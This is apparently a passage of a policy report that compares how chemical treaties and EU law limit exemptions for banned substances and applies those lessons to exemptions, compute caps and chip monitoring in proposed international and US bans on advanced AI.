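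The American figures are poor, however. Melymuk and colleagues describe a 3% fall, but their totals for the two years show a slight rise. More seriously, the American register listed 20,130 transformers between 1998 and 2018, while disposal records for the same period show that more than 180,000 were thrown away. American owners evidently disposed of many transformers that were never on the register, so the true stock may have fallen much further. The Czech estimate for 2016 is also uncertain, ranging from 0.3 to 62 tonnes, but even 62 tonnes would be a large fall.

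Canada passed its 2008 law partly to meet its commitments under the Stockholm Convention, so the treaty's deadline probably helped there. The deadline has done less in countries that lack money or disposal plants, and removing the exemption would not have given them those plants. Of the 23 countries that had achieved safe management of PCBs, all but Nepal, Kenya and Micronesia were rich or very highly developed.

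Delay has also caused harm, even though a transformer should become easier to give up as it ages and loses value to its owner. The longer PCB equipment stays in use, the more chances there are for its oil to leak or contaminate other oil, and for records of it to disappear. Some of the leaks and contamination happened before the convention, so the exemption can account for only part of the harm.

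### Methyl bromide in storage

Stockpiles cause a simpler kind of lock-in because they shrink with use. The methyl bromide committee of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2024) thinks that unreported stocks for controlled uses may total about 1,000 tonnes, roughly 350 times the last quantity the parties approved for Canada's strawberry nursery. The figure is an expert judgement rather than a count, because only countries that request exemptions have to report their stocks, and developing countries need not report what they held before their 2015 phase-out date. Some governments are also unsure whether their stocks are for controlled uses or for quarantine, which the treaty exempts.

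A country with stockpiles of a fumigant gas can stop asking for an exemption while its farmers use up old cylinders, and may ask again when the cylinders are empty. Any cylinders that leak would also release the gas without helping farmers.

The exemption probably helped some of the original stockpiles last longer, though it didn't create them, since they dated from before the phase-out. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, enough to cover about 1.8 years of the country's critical uses at the 2005 rate. In 2005 the United States acquired another 7,613 tonnes, newly produced or imported, for those uses, even though one condition of the exemption was that existing stocks could not meet the need. By the 2005 count, the companies still held 9,974 tonnes.

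The new production may still have been necessary, because the stocks belonged to private companies, which may have been holding them for quarantine, for customers abroad or for emergencies. But if the parties had required growers to use more of the stockpiled gas first, they could have approved less new production without any grower having to switch to an alternative sooner.

### Refrigerant in existing cooling equipment

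Air conditioners and refrigerators contain large amounts of gases that the Montreal Protocol controls. Its limits apply to production and to consumption, which is calculated from production and trade, so they don't require anyone to switch off a machine that already contains the gas. According to the Ozone Secretariat, some systems in developing countries still run on HCFC-22, an older refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. Converting them can be difficult because a new refrigerant may need different pressures, lubricants and safety measures.

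Machines that leak also need refilling, so they sustain demand for a gas after new models have stopped using it. Limits on supply can help. As developed countries cut their supply of new HFCs, recovered refrigerant became more valuable, and companies invested in preventing leaks and cleaning used gas for resale. Owners of old equipment therefore have a reason to look after the gas, unlike owners of PCB oil, who face only the cost of disposal.

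That reason disappears when no one will buy the gas. Early projects to destroy unwanted refrigerants missed their targets because transport was expensive, facilities were scarce and there was too little recoverable gas to keep them going. The Multilateral Fund has since given 127 developing countries $12 million to draw up inventories and collection plans. That averages about $94,000 per country, which may pay for an inventory but not for a collection system.

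The treaty added to this lock-in. In 2016 HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year, mostly because companies needed replacements for the CFCs and HCFCs that governments were phasing out. Companies thus filled millions of machines with HFCs. The Kigali Amendment reduces supply gradually, so companies can keep installing HFC equipment within the limits, and ten hot countries face no limit until 2028. Equipment they install before then will need servicing for years afterwards.

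### Spare parts and new equipment

The exemptions for UV-328, the plastics additive, cover both old and new products. The Stockholm Convention allows the chemical in new bumpers, radiator grilles and other vehicle parts until early 2030, when the usual five-year limit ends. Certain replacement parts are exempt for longer, until 2044 at the latest.

There is a reasonable case for exempting spare parts. Without an exemption, a manufacturer may have to redesign and retest a part for a machine it no longer sells, and an owner who cannot get the part might have to scrap a machine that otherwise works. But the longer new vehicles can contain UV-328, the more vehicles will later need such parts.

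Suppose manufacturers build 1 million cars a year with a banned additive, and each car lasts exactly 15 years. When the ban starts, 15 million of these cars are on the road, with an average of 7.5 years left. If spare parts are exempt but new cars are not, the exemption has to cover 112.5 million car-years, and the last car goes out of service 15 years after the ban starts. If new cars can also contain the additive for five more years, another 5 million cars add 75 million car-years, which increases the need for spare parts by two-thirds, and the last car goes out of service after 20 years.

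| Chemical | New production | New equipment | Existing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs | Banned | Banned | Efforts to end use by 2025 |
| Dechlorane Plus | Banned | Exempt in aerospace, defence and medical imaging | Some repairs and replacement parts exempt |
| UV-328 | Allowed for exempted uses | Exempt in vehicle parts and some other products | Some replacement parts exempt until 2044 at the latest |
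| HFCs | Allowed within falling limits | Allowed | No limit on keeping it in use |

The PCB exemption caused the least new lock-in because it let nobody add to the stock. The treaty permits factories to keep making UV-328, and suppliers of spare parts could keep buying it until 2044. Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, falls between the two. Its users can still make new products with it, but nobody can make more of the chemical in countries bound by the listing, so the shrinking supply should push users towards a substitute.

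These differences may be partly due to when governments acted. By the time they negotiated the Stockholm Convention, nearly every PCB factory had closed, so they gave up little by banning new equipment. Vehicle makers were still using UV-328 when the parties listed it, and a ban on new parts containing it would have required these companies to change their products at once.

Rules for existing equipment also depend on being able to identify it. Melymuk and colleagues point out that PCBs were a fairly easy case because most were in large machines owned by large companies. Even so, many inventories are incomplete. Newer chemicals such as chlorinated paraffins are in ordinary products owned by millions of people. According to IPEN (2025), a report from the convention's review committee shows that parties can't routinely identify listed chemicals in products. IPEN wants every exemption to come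 with a means of identification and none to last more than five years from the outset.

For spare parts, identification is a more useful demand than a five-year limit, because the limit would expire long before many of the machines wear out. Without a label or record, a customs officer can't tell whether a bumper contains UV-328, or whether it is meant for repairing an old car or building a new one. After 2044, the officer will only need to know whether the part contains UV-328.

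## The three safeguards compared

Three safeguards can stop an exemption from outlasting the need for it. A sunset clause ends the exemption on a set date, such as 2044, unless someone acts to extend it. Under case-by-case technical review, experts assess each requested use and quantity before the parties approve it. An applicant burden of proof requires whoever wants to continue a banned use to show that it meets the legal conditions.

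Most regimes mix these safeguards, so the table uses the regime that relies most on each one.

| | Sunset clause (Stockholm Convention) | Case-by-case technical review (Montreal Protocol) | Applicant burden of proof (REACH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act for the use to continue | A state registers, then asks for an extension | A government nominates a use and a quantity, usually every year | A company applies, then files a review report |
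| Who must prove what | Registration needs no proof; for an extension, the state must justify its need | The government must show that the use is essential or critical and has no feasible alternative | The company must show that it controls the risk, or that benefits outweigh risks and no suitable alternative exists |
| Who decides | The conference of the parties | The parties, on expert advice | The European Commission, after expert opinions and a vote by member states |
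| What happens in a deadlock | The exemption ends | The parties approve no new supply | The use continues if the company applied on time |
| What it costs to run | Little: a register and a few decisions | An expert committee every year, with over 140 nominations for 2005 alone | A full file from each applicant and months of work by two committees |
| How it has failed | Nobody checks whether use stopped, and some listings have much later dates | Early approvals were generous, and some renewals became routine | The Commission accepted weak evidence and decided years late |

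### When the decision-makers can't agree

The regimes differ most in what happens to a permitted use when nobody reaches a decision. The use of mercury catalysts to produce vinyl chloride, which has no fixed end date under the Minamata Convention, is a fourth case.

| Rule | Legal text | Result of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm extension | Article 4: a registration expires after five years unless the conference extends it | The exemption ends |
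| Critical use of methyl bromide | Article 2H: production and consumption are zero except for what the parties decide to permit | No new supply, though old stocks remain |
| Mercury catalysts for vinyl chloride | Annex B: use must end five years after the conference finds the alternatives feasible | The use continues |
| REACH authorisation | Article 56: a timely applicant may continue until the Commission decides | The use continues |

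Suppose a decision needs the consent of ten parties, and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting. All ten will agree only about 35% of the time. In the other 65% of cases, the permitted use ends if it needs a decision to continue, but continues if it needs a decision to end, even though the parties' opinions are the same.

The Stockholm rule is the clearest of the four. Even closing an exemption to newcomers takes no vote. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Exemptions*, the conference simply noted that registration had closed for lindane as a lice treatment and for several uses of PFOS. But the rule has not been seriously tested, because the only state that asked for more time got it.

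The critical-use rule did face a deadlock. The parties failed to agree in November 2003, but the phase-out date was still 13 months away, which left time for a special meeting. Formally, the United States was in the weaker position, since no agreement meant no new methyl bromide. It still got most of what it wanted, probably because other governments feared losing its cooperation. American companies also held enough methyl bromide to cover the country's critical uses for almost two years, so a continued deadlock would not have cut off growers' supply immediately.

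Users of mercury catalysts in vinyl chloride production lose nothing from delay. The conference has postponed its finding twice and next meets in June 2027, so mercury catalysts can't become illegal under this rule before mid-2032. Each further postponement would add about two years.

REACH is the least obvious case, because its authorisations have review periods that look like expiry dates. Under Article 61, if the holder files its review report at least 18 months before the period ends, the authorisation continues until the Commission decides. It therefore ends with the review period only if the holder does not file in time, as happened with the lead chromate authorisation for road markings.

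Ending a use by default also has drawbacks. A patient could lose an inhaler because diplomats disagreed about something else, and a single hostile government could demand a favour in return for its consent. The Montreal Protocol's parties dealt with part of this problem in 1997 by letting a government use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency after notifying the Secretariat. Another option, which none of these regimes has tried, is to halve the permitted quantity for each year without a decision. A use of 100 tonnes would fall to about 6 tonnes after four years, so neither side could get everything it wanted by stalling.

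### Reviewers who depend on industry

The people who know most about whether a substitute works often sell or use the banned chemical. The methyl bromide experts couldn't check every claim, and the EU's chromium assessors had exposure data from very few plating sites. Putting the burden of proof on applicants should help, because gaps in the evidence then count against them, but only if the authorities are willing to refuse incomplete applications.

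Some reviewers also have a stake in the result. An expert on soil fumigation may well have worked for growers or a pesticide company, and a committee that excluded all such people would know less about fumigation. In 2012 the Montreal Protocol's parties adopted guidelines that require members of its expert panel to disclose their interests. Disclosure is a reasonable compromise, but it can't fill gaps in the data, which seem to have done more damage than conflicts of interest in the cases above. The guidelines also don't cover governments, which judge market disruption for themselves.

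Companies that would profit from the ban, like the inhaler makers with CFC-free products, can be a useful check on the applicants. Reviewers should ask such rivals for evidence where they exist, though the rivals' claims will also be self-interested, since they benefit if the exemption is refused.

### The EU's proposed PFAS restriction

The EU is planning a law that combines elements of all three safeguards. It would ban making, selling or using all PFAS, a family of more than 10,000 fluorinated chemicals that includes PFOA and PFOS. Uses with a "derogation", the EU's term for an exemption, would still be allowed. The Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed the law in January 2023 (de la Flor Tejero, 2026, *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*).

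Europe's general PFAS ban would start 18 months after the law takes effect, and most derogations would last another 5 or 12 years, according to *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026), an analysis by the law firm White & Case. If the law took effect at the start of 2028, those derogations would end in mid-2034 or mid-2041.

Each derogation would cover everyone with the same use, so thousands of companies would not have to apply separately. Extending a derogation would require a change in the law, so delay would work against the users. The plan improves on REACH authorisation in both respects. But a company that could already switch would get the same extra years as one that couldn't.

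ECHA's two expert committees disagree about how many derogations to allow. The risk committee estimates that a full ban would prevent 96% of emissions over 30 years, or about 3.3 million tonnes. The proposed derogations would lower that to 76%, adding roughly 700,000 tonnes and making the remaining emissions six times as large. The committee supports sector-specific derogations only for protective equipment and its waterproofing, which would add an estimated 5,900 tonnes.

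The socio-economic committee weighs costs against benefits and supports many more derogations. In its draft opinion of March 2026, it accepted most of those for medical devices and several for electronics and semiconductors. It also observed that the five- and twelve-year periods were rather arbitrary. Periods that don't reflect how long substitution takes will be too long for some users and too short for others, who will then ask for more time.

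The draft treated missing evidence in two ways. The five governments had proposed permanent derogations for active ingredients in pesticides and medicines without assessing what a ban would do, and the committee found that making them permanent was unjustified. In response to industry comments, the governments had also added eight sectors, including military equipment, seals and printing, which neither committee evaluated in detail. The draft recommended a temporary derogation for all uses in these sectors until they are evaluated.

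If that temporary derogation has a fixed end date, the sectors will have a reason to supply evidence quickly. If it lasts until the evaluation is complete, it will work like the vinyl chloride rule, and companies will gain from every year of delay.

The committees also differ over what exempted users should have to report. The risk committee wants labels, emissions monitoring and a plan for each site that justifies its use of PFAS. The socio-economic committee doubts that authorities could enforce some of this, and sees little value in annual reports on derogations of only five years. But those derogations will be debated first, and without reports the authorities would again depend on whatever users chose to tell them.

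The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. It supports a ban with justified exceptions, and ECHA will send both committees' opinions to the Commission by the end of the year, according to ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026). Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the legislation. Member states will then consider the Commission's draft, and the European Parliament and Council will scrutinise it, as Arnold & Porter's *ECHA committees advance broad PFAS restriction under REACH* (2026) explains. None of the derogation dates is law yet, so a deadlock now would leave every use legal unless other laws restrict it.

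Campaigners want few derogations, all with strict time limits, according to the EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS "forever chemicals"* (2026). But strict time limits will achieve little without inspections. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS* (2026) found that a third of member states carry out no checks to enforce the existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law.

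### Essential uses in EU policy

A cost-benefit test can protect a use that nobody needs if enough jobs depend on it. Under the essential-use concept, the first question is whether society needs the use at all. *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out* (Cousins et al., 2019) adapted this concept from the Montreal Protocol's 1992 test. It classed PFAS in ski wax as non-essential, and most firefighting foam as substitutable because other products can do the same necessary job. It classed certain medical devices as essential, but only until someone develops an alternative.

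The EU's chemicals strategy similarly aimed to phase out PFAS unless their use is essential, according to Ineris' *Progress on the definition of "essential use"* (2024). In April 2024 the Commission published criteria for essential use. Like the Montreal test, they require a use to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and to have no acceptable alternative. Their stated aim, quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *EC Communication Defines Principles on Limiting Most Harmful Chemicals to Essential Uses*, was to end non-essential uses faster while giving essential ones more time.

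Mayer Brown's *The essential use concept* (2024) points out that these criteria have no legal effect until legislation adopts them. The revision of REACH could have adopted them, but the Commission abandoned it in April 2026. The socio-economic committee therefore judged the PFAS derogations by whether their costs were proportionate to their benefits. The Commission and member states could still use the criteria to guide their choice among the derogations.

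The concept's main advantage is that it reduces dependence on industry data. Officials don't need a company's accounts to decide that society can function without fluorinated ski wax, so they can spend their time on harder cases. The concept would also have ruled out the request for methyl bromide on golf courses.

Deciding which uses to exempt is difficult because people disagree about what society needs. The socio-economic committee considered a derogation for fluorinated plastic strings used by professional musicians, lasting 12 years after the transition. It said this could be justified, but that the decision depended on how much policymakers valued culture. The Montreal test explicitly covers cultural and intellectual life, so the strings might pass it. A stricter reading of "critical for the functioning of society" would exclude them. An industry with good lobbyists will probably argue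 for the wider reading.

### Which combinations suit which users

The record supports a fixed end date, with extensions only for applicants who prove their need to independent experts. The critical-use exemption for methyl bromide came closest to this, and developed countries' requests fell almost to zero. REACH has a stricter test of alternatives, but chromium platers continued for years because they could do so without a decision. This suggests that whether use can continue without a decision matters more than the standard of proof. The comparison is only suggestive because the chemicals and industries differ, and methyl bromide may have been easier to replace.

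Large manufacturers that can already identify a substitute probably need only a deadline, because they know what they use and can plan around it. Annual reviews would mostly give them chances to ask for more. Reviews are more useful where substitutes arrive one at a time, as they did for different asthma drugs, because experts can reduce the permitted quantity as each one arrives. For a small, stable group such as the last strawberry nurseries, a declining schedule agreed in advance would prevent renewals from becoming routine.

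Small firms are harder to deal with because a plating shop, for example, may not be able to afford a good application, and when one supplier applied on everyone's behalf, the evidence was poor. A general rule that limits exposure would protect workers sooner, and an end date like those in the PFAS proposal would keep firms under pressure to substitute.

An exemption for owners of old equipment needs an end date based on how long the equipment lasts, a ban on adding more of it, and a label that inspectors can check. Poor owners also need help with disposal, since a deadline may otherwise encourage dumping.

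None of the three safeguards suits an unlicensed gold miner, who can't file an application and may never hear of the deadline. Miners need training and equipment first. A government could then set an end date for mercury sales instead of demanding proof from each miner.

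## Exemptions in a treaty restricting advanced AI

Governments have not yet agreed on a treaty that bans or limits advanced AI, so AI exemptions have no history to compare with that of the exemptions for inhalers or methyl bromide. But exemptions already appear in an AI convention that governments have signed and in a draft ban written by researchers. A bill in the US Congress takes a stricter approach.

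### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The treaty commits its parties to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't ban any kind of AI.

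Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention's scope. Parties also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities comply with international law. The convention doesn't cover most research on systems not yet available for use either. These exemptions have no expiry date or limit on quantity.

The Council of Europe's AI convention applies in full to public authorities, but each party chooses how to cover private companies. It must declare whether it will apply the convention's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway will apply the chapters and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act, which excludes systems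 used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatures, counting the EU's as one. Its only ratification was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including three from members.

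It is unclear whether the exemptions led to any of these signatures. Eleven states outside the Council helped draft the convention, according to Data Phoenix, a technology news site. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed. The other six (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and the Holy See) have not, although they were offered the same exemptions. The convention's published documents don't show which governments asked for the security exemption, or whether any would have refused to sign without it.

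The declarations on private companies may eventually provide better evidence, because they show which governments use the looser option. So far only Ukraine has clearly chosen it. If most of the other signatories also choose it when they ratify, having the option probably mattered to them. Signing is weak evidence of commitment. The United States signed on the first day, in September 2024, but had not ratified two years later.

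A wide security exemption also does less damage to this human-rights convention than it would to a ban on building dangerous AI systems. The convention can still govern how welfare offices and courts use AI if armies are exempt. The same exemption in a ban would exempt some of the organisations best able to build such systems.

### The exemptions in a draft ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed draft ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the chemical weapons ban and the Nuclear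 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The MIRI draft limits training, the process that sets a model's internal numbers. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
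| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Running models that already exist | Allowed |
| Owning chips equal to 16 or fewer Nvidia H100s | No monitoring |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A technical body may grant exemptions from the limits. Article IV mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the body's director-general considers safe. An exempted project can exceed even the 10²⁴ cap if the body oversees it. Article IV does not set an expiry date for exemptions, limit their total quantity or require a test of whether a substitute exists.

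The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body's decisions, so either could block a new exemption. But the veto also seems to cover decisions to withdraw an exemption. That would let either government keep an exemption in force after the other had lost confidence in it, much as a single party can delay the end of mercury catalyst use in vinyl chloride production.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

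Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The proposed American law would also direct the government to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes banning any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. It mentions no exemptions, though a summary this short might omit them. Its definition of superintelligence is broad enough to include a system that only matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. The chemical weapons ban also has a very broad definition, but it exempts permitted purposes.

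The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A delay in approval would therefore keep a new system off the market, whereas under REACH a delay helps a company that applied on time.

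Critics object most to how much the bill would ban. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies develop now. This conclusion seems right if the sponsors' description is accurate.

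Even a nearly complete ban on possession needs an exemption for the people who carry it out. The new department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, and somebody has to hold a system while removing them.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A ban that narrow would need fewer exemptions because it would not cover systems such as those that read medical scans.

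### The case for and against AI exemptions

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposes the Sanders–Casar bill because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. ITIF objects to the whole ban, but the medical and scientific benefits it lists are what an exemption for those fields would try to preserve. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

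Scher and colleagues defend some exemptions even though they consider superintelligence an extinction risk. They want people to keep the benefits of existing models and of narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They compare this aim with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose preamble says that peaceful nuclear technology should be available to every party. They admit that their draft may not balance benefits and drawbacks in the best way.

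They strongly oppose an exemption for research on better general AI methods, arguing that a limit on computing power would achieve little if researchers could keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and hope to confine the restriction to a small part of computer science.

The two sides disagree partly about whether the useful systems are also the dangerous ones. If narrow medical models provide most of the medical benefit, exempting them adds little risk. But ITIF attributes the benefits to "more capable AI systems". If it is right, an exemption that preserved those benefits would permit much of what the treaty was meant to stop.

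### Five likely claimants

The chemical treaties suggest checking three things before granting an exemption: whether the user has a substitute, whether outsiders can measure the use, and whether the exempted activity is what makes the technology dangerous.

| Claimant | Substitute | Measurement | Is the exempted activity the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence bodies | Existing models for many tasks, but none for matching a rival | Hard, because of secrecy | Yes, if they train frontier models |
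| Safety research | Existing models for some questions | Computation is measurable, but purpose is not | Only if it creates stronger models |
| Medical and scientific systems | Narrow models, where they work well enough | Fairly easy for narrow models | Rarely for narrow models, often for general ones |
| Models already deployed | Older or weaker models | Possible in data centres, but not for downloaded copies | Increasingly, if they speed up AI research |
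| Existing data centres | Other computing work | Easy for large sites | Not by themselves, but they allow rapid violations |

A national security exemption for military and intelligence bodies is the concession most likely to be made to get states to join. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, and they consider the United States and China essential. But a general exemption would let these governments hire the same companies that the treaty had stopped. The treaty might then gain its most important members without covering their most dangerous projects.

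Armed forces want stronger AI largely because a rival might have it, so the closest substitute for having it is proof that the rival has stopped. Secret exempted projects would make that proof impossible. A better rule would let armed forces run existing models but hold them to the same training limits as everyone else. Inspectors would then need to establish only whether chips were training a model or running one, not what soldiers were using it for. Governments might still refuse, because they would have to open classified data centres to inspectors.

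Safety researchers can study many problems in existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Some questions may arise only in more capable systems, but training one to study it would create the danger the treaty is supposed to prevent.

The exemption for safety evaluations in the MIRI draft is less alarming than it looks, because evaluators need it only when they retrain a model, for example to find out whether it has hidden abilities. Asking a model questions doesn't change its internal numbers, so it doesn't count as training and needs no exemption. A treaty could allow a fixed amount of retraining inside a secure facility and require evaluators to delete the retrained version afterwards.

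The harder request would come from companies that want AI to do safety research itself. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and one of Anthropic's teams works on it. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would work, because a system capable enough to solve the safety problem quickly might be unsafe. Other researchers are more hopeful, but an exemption for automated safety research would be very difficult to police, since the same system could also work on making AI more capable.

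A medical model trained only on X-rays is easy to tell from a general one. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see the training code and data before approving a run, so they could check that a developer's "medical" model would not be trained on most of the internet. Some narrow biology models could still help people design dangerous organisms, so a treaty should require a check on each model rather than exempt all medical systems.

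Exempting general models for scientific use would be much riskier. A developer could truthfully say that a model was for drug discovery even though it could also write malicious software or design other AI systems. The exemption should therefore depend far more on what the model can do than on the developer's purpose. The chemical weapons ban supports this, because its quantity limits have been easier to check than its permitted purposes.

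Millions of people and companies rely on existing models, so banning these models overnight would quickly provoke opposition. Weaker models could replace them for some tasks. But developers have released many models openly, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now stop people from running those. They propose limiting only large amounts of further training.

Their draft assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave in use. They warned in 2025 that this would no longer hold once AI could substantially automate its own development, because existing models could then find more efficient methods and undermine the limits on computing. By November 2026 that warning had become more urgent. Reason reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR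 attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

An unconditional exemption for deployed models would help undermine the rest of the treaty by allowing their use in frontier AI research. Negotiators could instead allow ordinary use and ban that research use. Companies that host the strongest models could enforce this fairly well by checking customers' use, although somebody would also have to check the companies' own researchers. Neither check would cover downloaded copies.

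The owner of an existing data centre has already paid for its chips and will want to keep them in use. But unlike a methyl bromide factory, a data centre can switch to permitted work, such as running existing models or ordinary cloud computing. The MIRI draft would let large data centres stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as inspectors can monitor them.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. The bigger problem with large sites is how quickly they could exceed the treaty's 10²⁴ cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach it. At the same rate, 100,000 would take less than three hours. A government could therefore break the treaty before other governments had time to respond, so exempted data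 centres need continuous monitoring.

A separate Sanders bill was introduced in the U.S. Senate in March. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt data centre construction until Congress passes a law on the dangers of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that also covers "upgrading". A construction freeze would limit future lock-in, but it would not control how anyone uses chips already installed.

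### What the chemical record suggests

Members of an AI treaty could follow the Montreal Protocol's example by approving a fixed amount of training each year for a named project and requiring the developer to account for it afterwards. This would improve on the open-ended exemptions in the MIRI draft. Reviewers should also be able to approve less than a developer requests.

Independent reviewers would be hard to find, because most people who understand frontier training work, or used to work, for companies that do it. Competitors could help by arguing that an exemption is unnecessary, as the makers of CFC-free inhalers did. But an AI company whose rival requests an exemption might prefer to request one too.

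Each exemption should end on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. The safeguards' record suggests that the default outcome when nobody decides matters more than the standard of proof. Under the MIRI draft, this rule would require both the United States and China to approve an extension, so either could end the other's exempted project by doing nothing. Each would know the rule before it started a project, which makes it less harsh than it may sound.

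The end date would have to cover use of the finished model as well as its training. If a hospital's permission to train a model expires but the hospital can keep running the model, the expiry has little effect. The operator could apply for separate permission to keep using the model, which should be easier to get for a narrow model that has caused no problems.

The loss of funding under the Kigali Amendment probably discouraged some hot countries from using their exemption. An AI treaty could also discourage the use of exemptions, for instance by giving a state that runs an exempted project less access to shared computing facilities or imported chips. The MIRI draft already uses chips to attract members, with a presumption that sales to parties will be approved and sales to outsiders refused.

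Restricting chips would work best against states that import them. American companies design most AI chips and China has a growing supply chain of its own, so the two most important parties would be affected least, just as the UAE would lose almost nothing by using the Kigali exemption. Inspection might be a better condition to impose on the great powers. If every exempted project had to admit the other side's inspectors for as long as it ran, governments would have a good reason to do the work another way if they could.

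The PCB inventories were incomplete decades after production stopped. To avoid this, the MIRI draft would require a register of every chip cluster above the 16-H100 threshold within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. These rules are stricter than anything in the Stockholm Convention, but they are also more feasible, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, whereas PCBs had spread through power grids before anyone counted them.

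AI chips typically last only a few years, much less than an electrical transformer. An exemption for existing chips would shrink quickly if owners couldn't replace them. To keep the benefits of running AI, the MIRI draft allows new production and makes an annual limit on it optional. But the history of spare parts and refrigerants suggests that the limit should be compulsory from the start.

### A computing allowance that grows by itself

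These lessons depend on a permitted quantity staying equally dangerous over time. A tonne of methyl bromide destroys as much ozone in 2026 as it did in 2005. The parties to the Montreal Protocol misjudged how much feedstock would leak, but the chemicals did not become more harmful. A fixed amount of computing, however, produces a more capable model each time researchers find a better method.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a treaty with a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁴ after one year, 9 × 10²⁴ after two and 27 × 10²⁴ after three.

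Efficiency may now be improving faster than that. METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't measure efficiency directly, because models also improve when companies spend more on computing. But if the pace of efficiency gains had also doubled, each year would bring two years of the old progress, a ninefold gain instead of a threefold one. Restrictions on research could slow the gains, though nobody knows by how much.

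| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective allowance after three years | Cap needed to hold capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1.5× | 3.4× | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 months |
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 9× | 729× | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 day |

The last column matters for the small clusters that the MIRI draft excludes from monitoring by definition. Breaking the cap with 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be impractical today. After three years of threefold gains, anyone with that equipment could use the exclusion to get around the ban, matching the largest run now permitted in under a month without inspectors knowing.

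Negotiators could lower the cap as methods improve. Under the MIRI draft, the director-general can cut the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the cut lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, approves it. If either government refuses, the old limits return, and their effective value keeps growing by about 10% a month if methods improve at the historical rate. It would be safer to write an annual cut of two-thirds into the treaty and require both governments to agree before suspending it.

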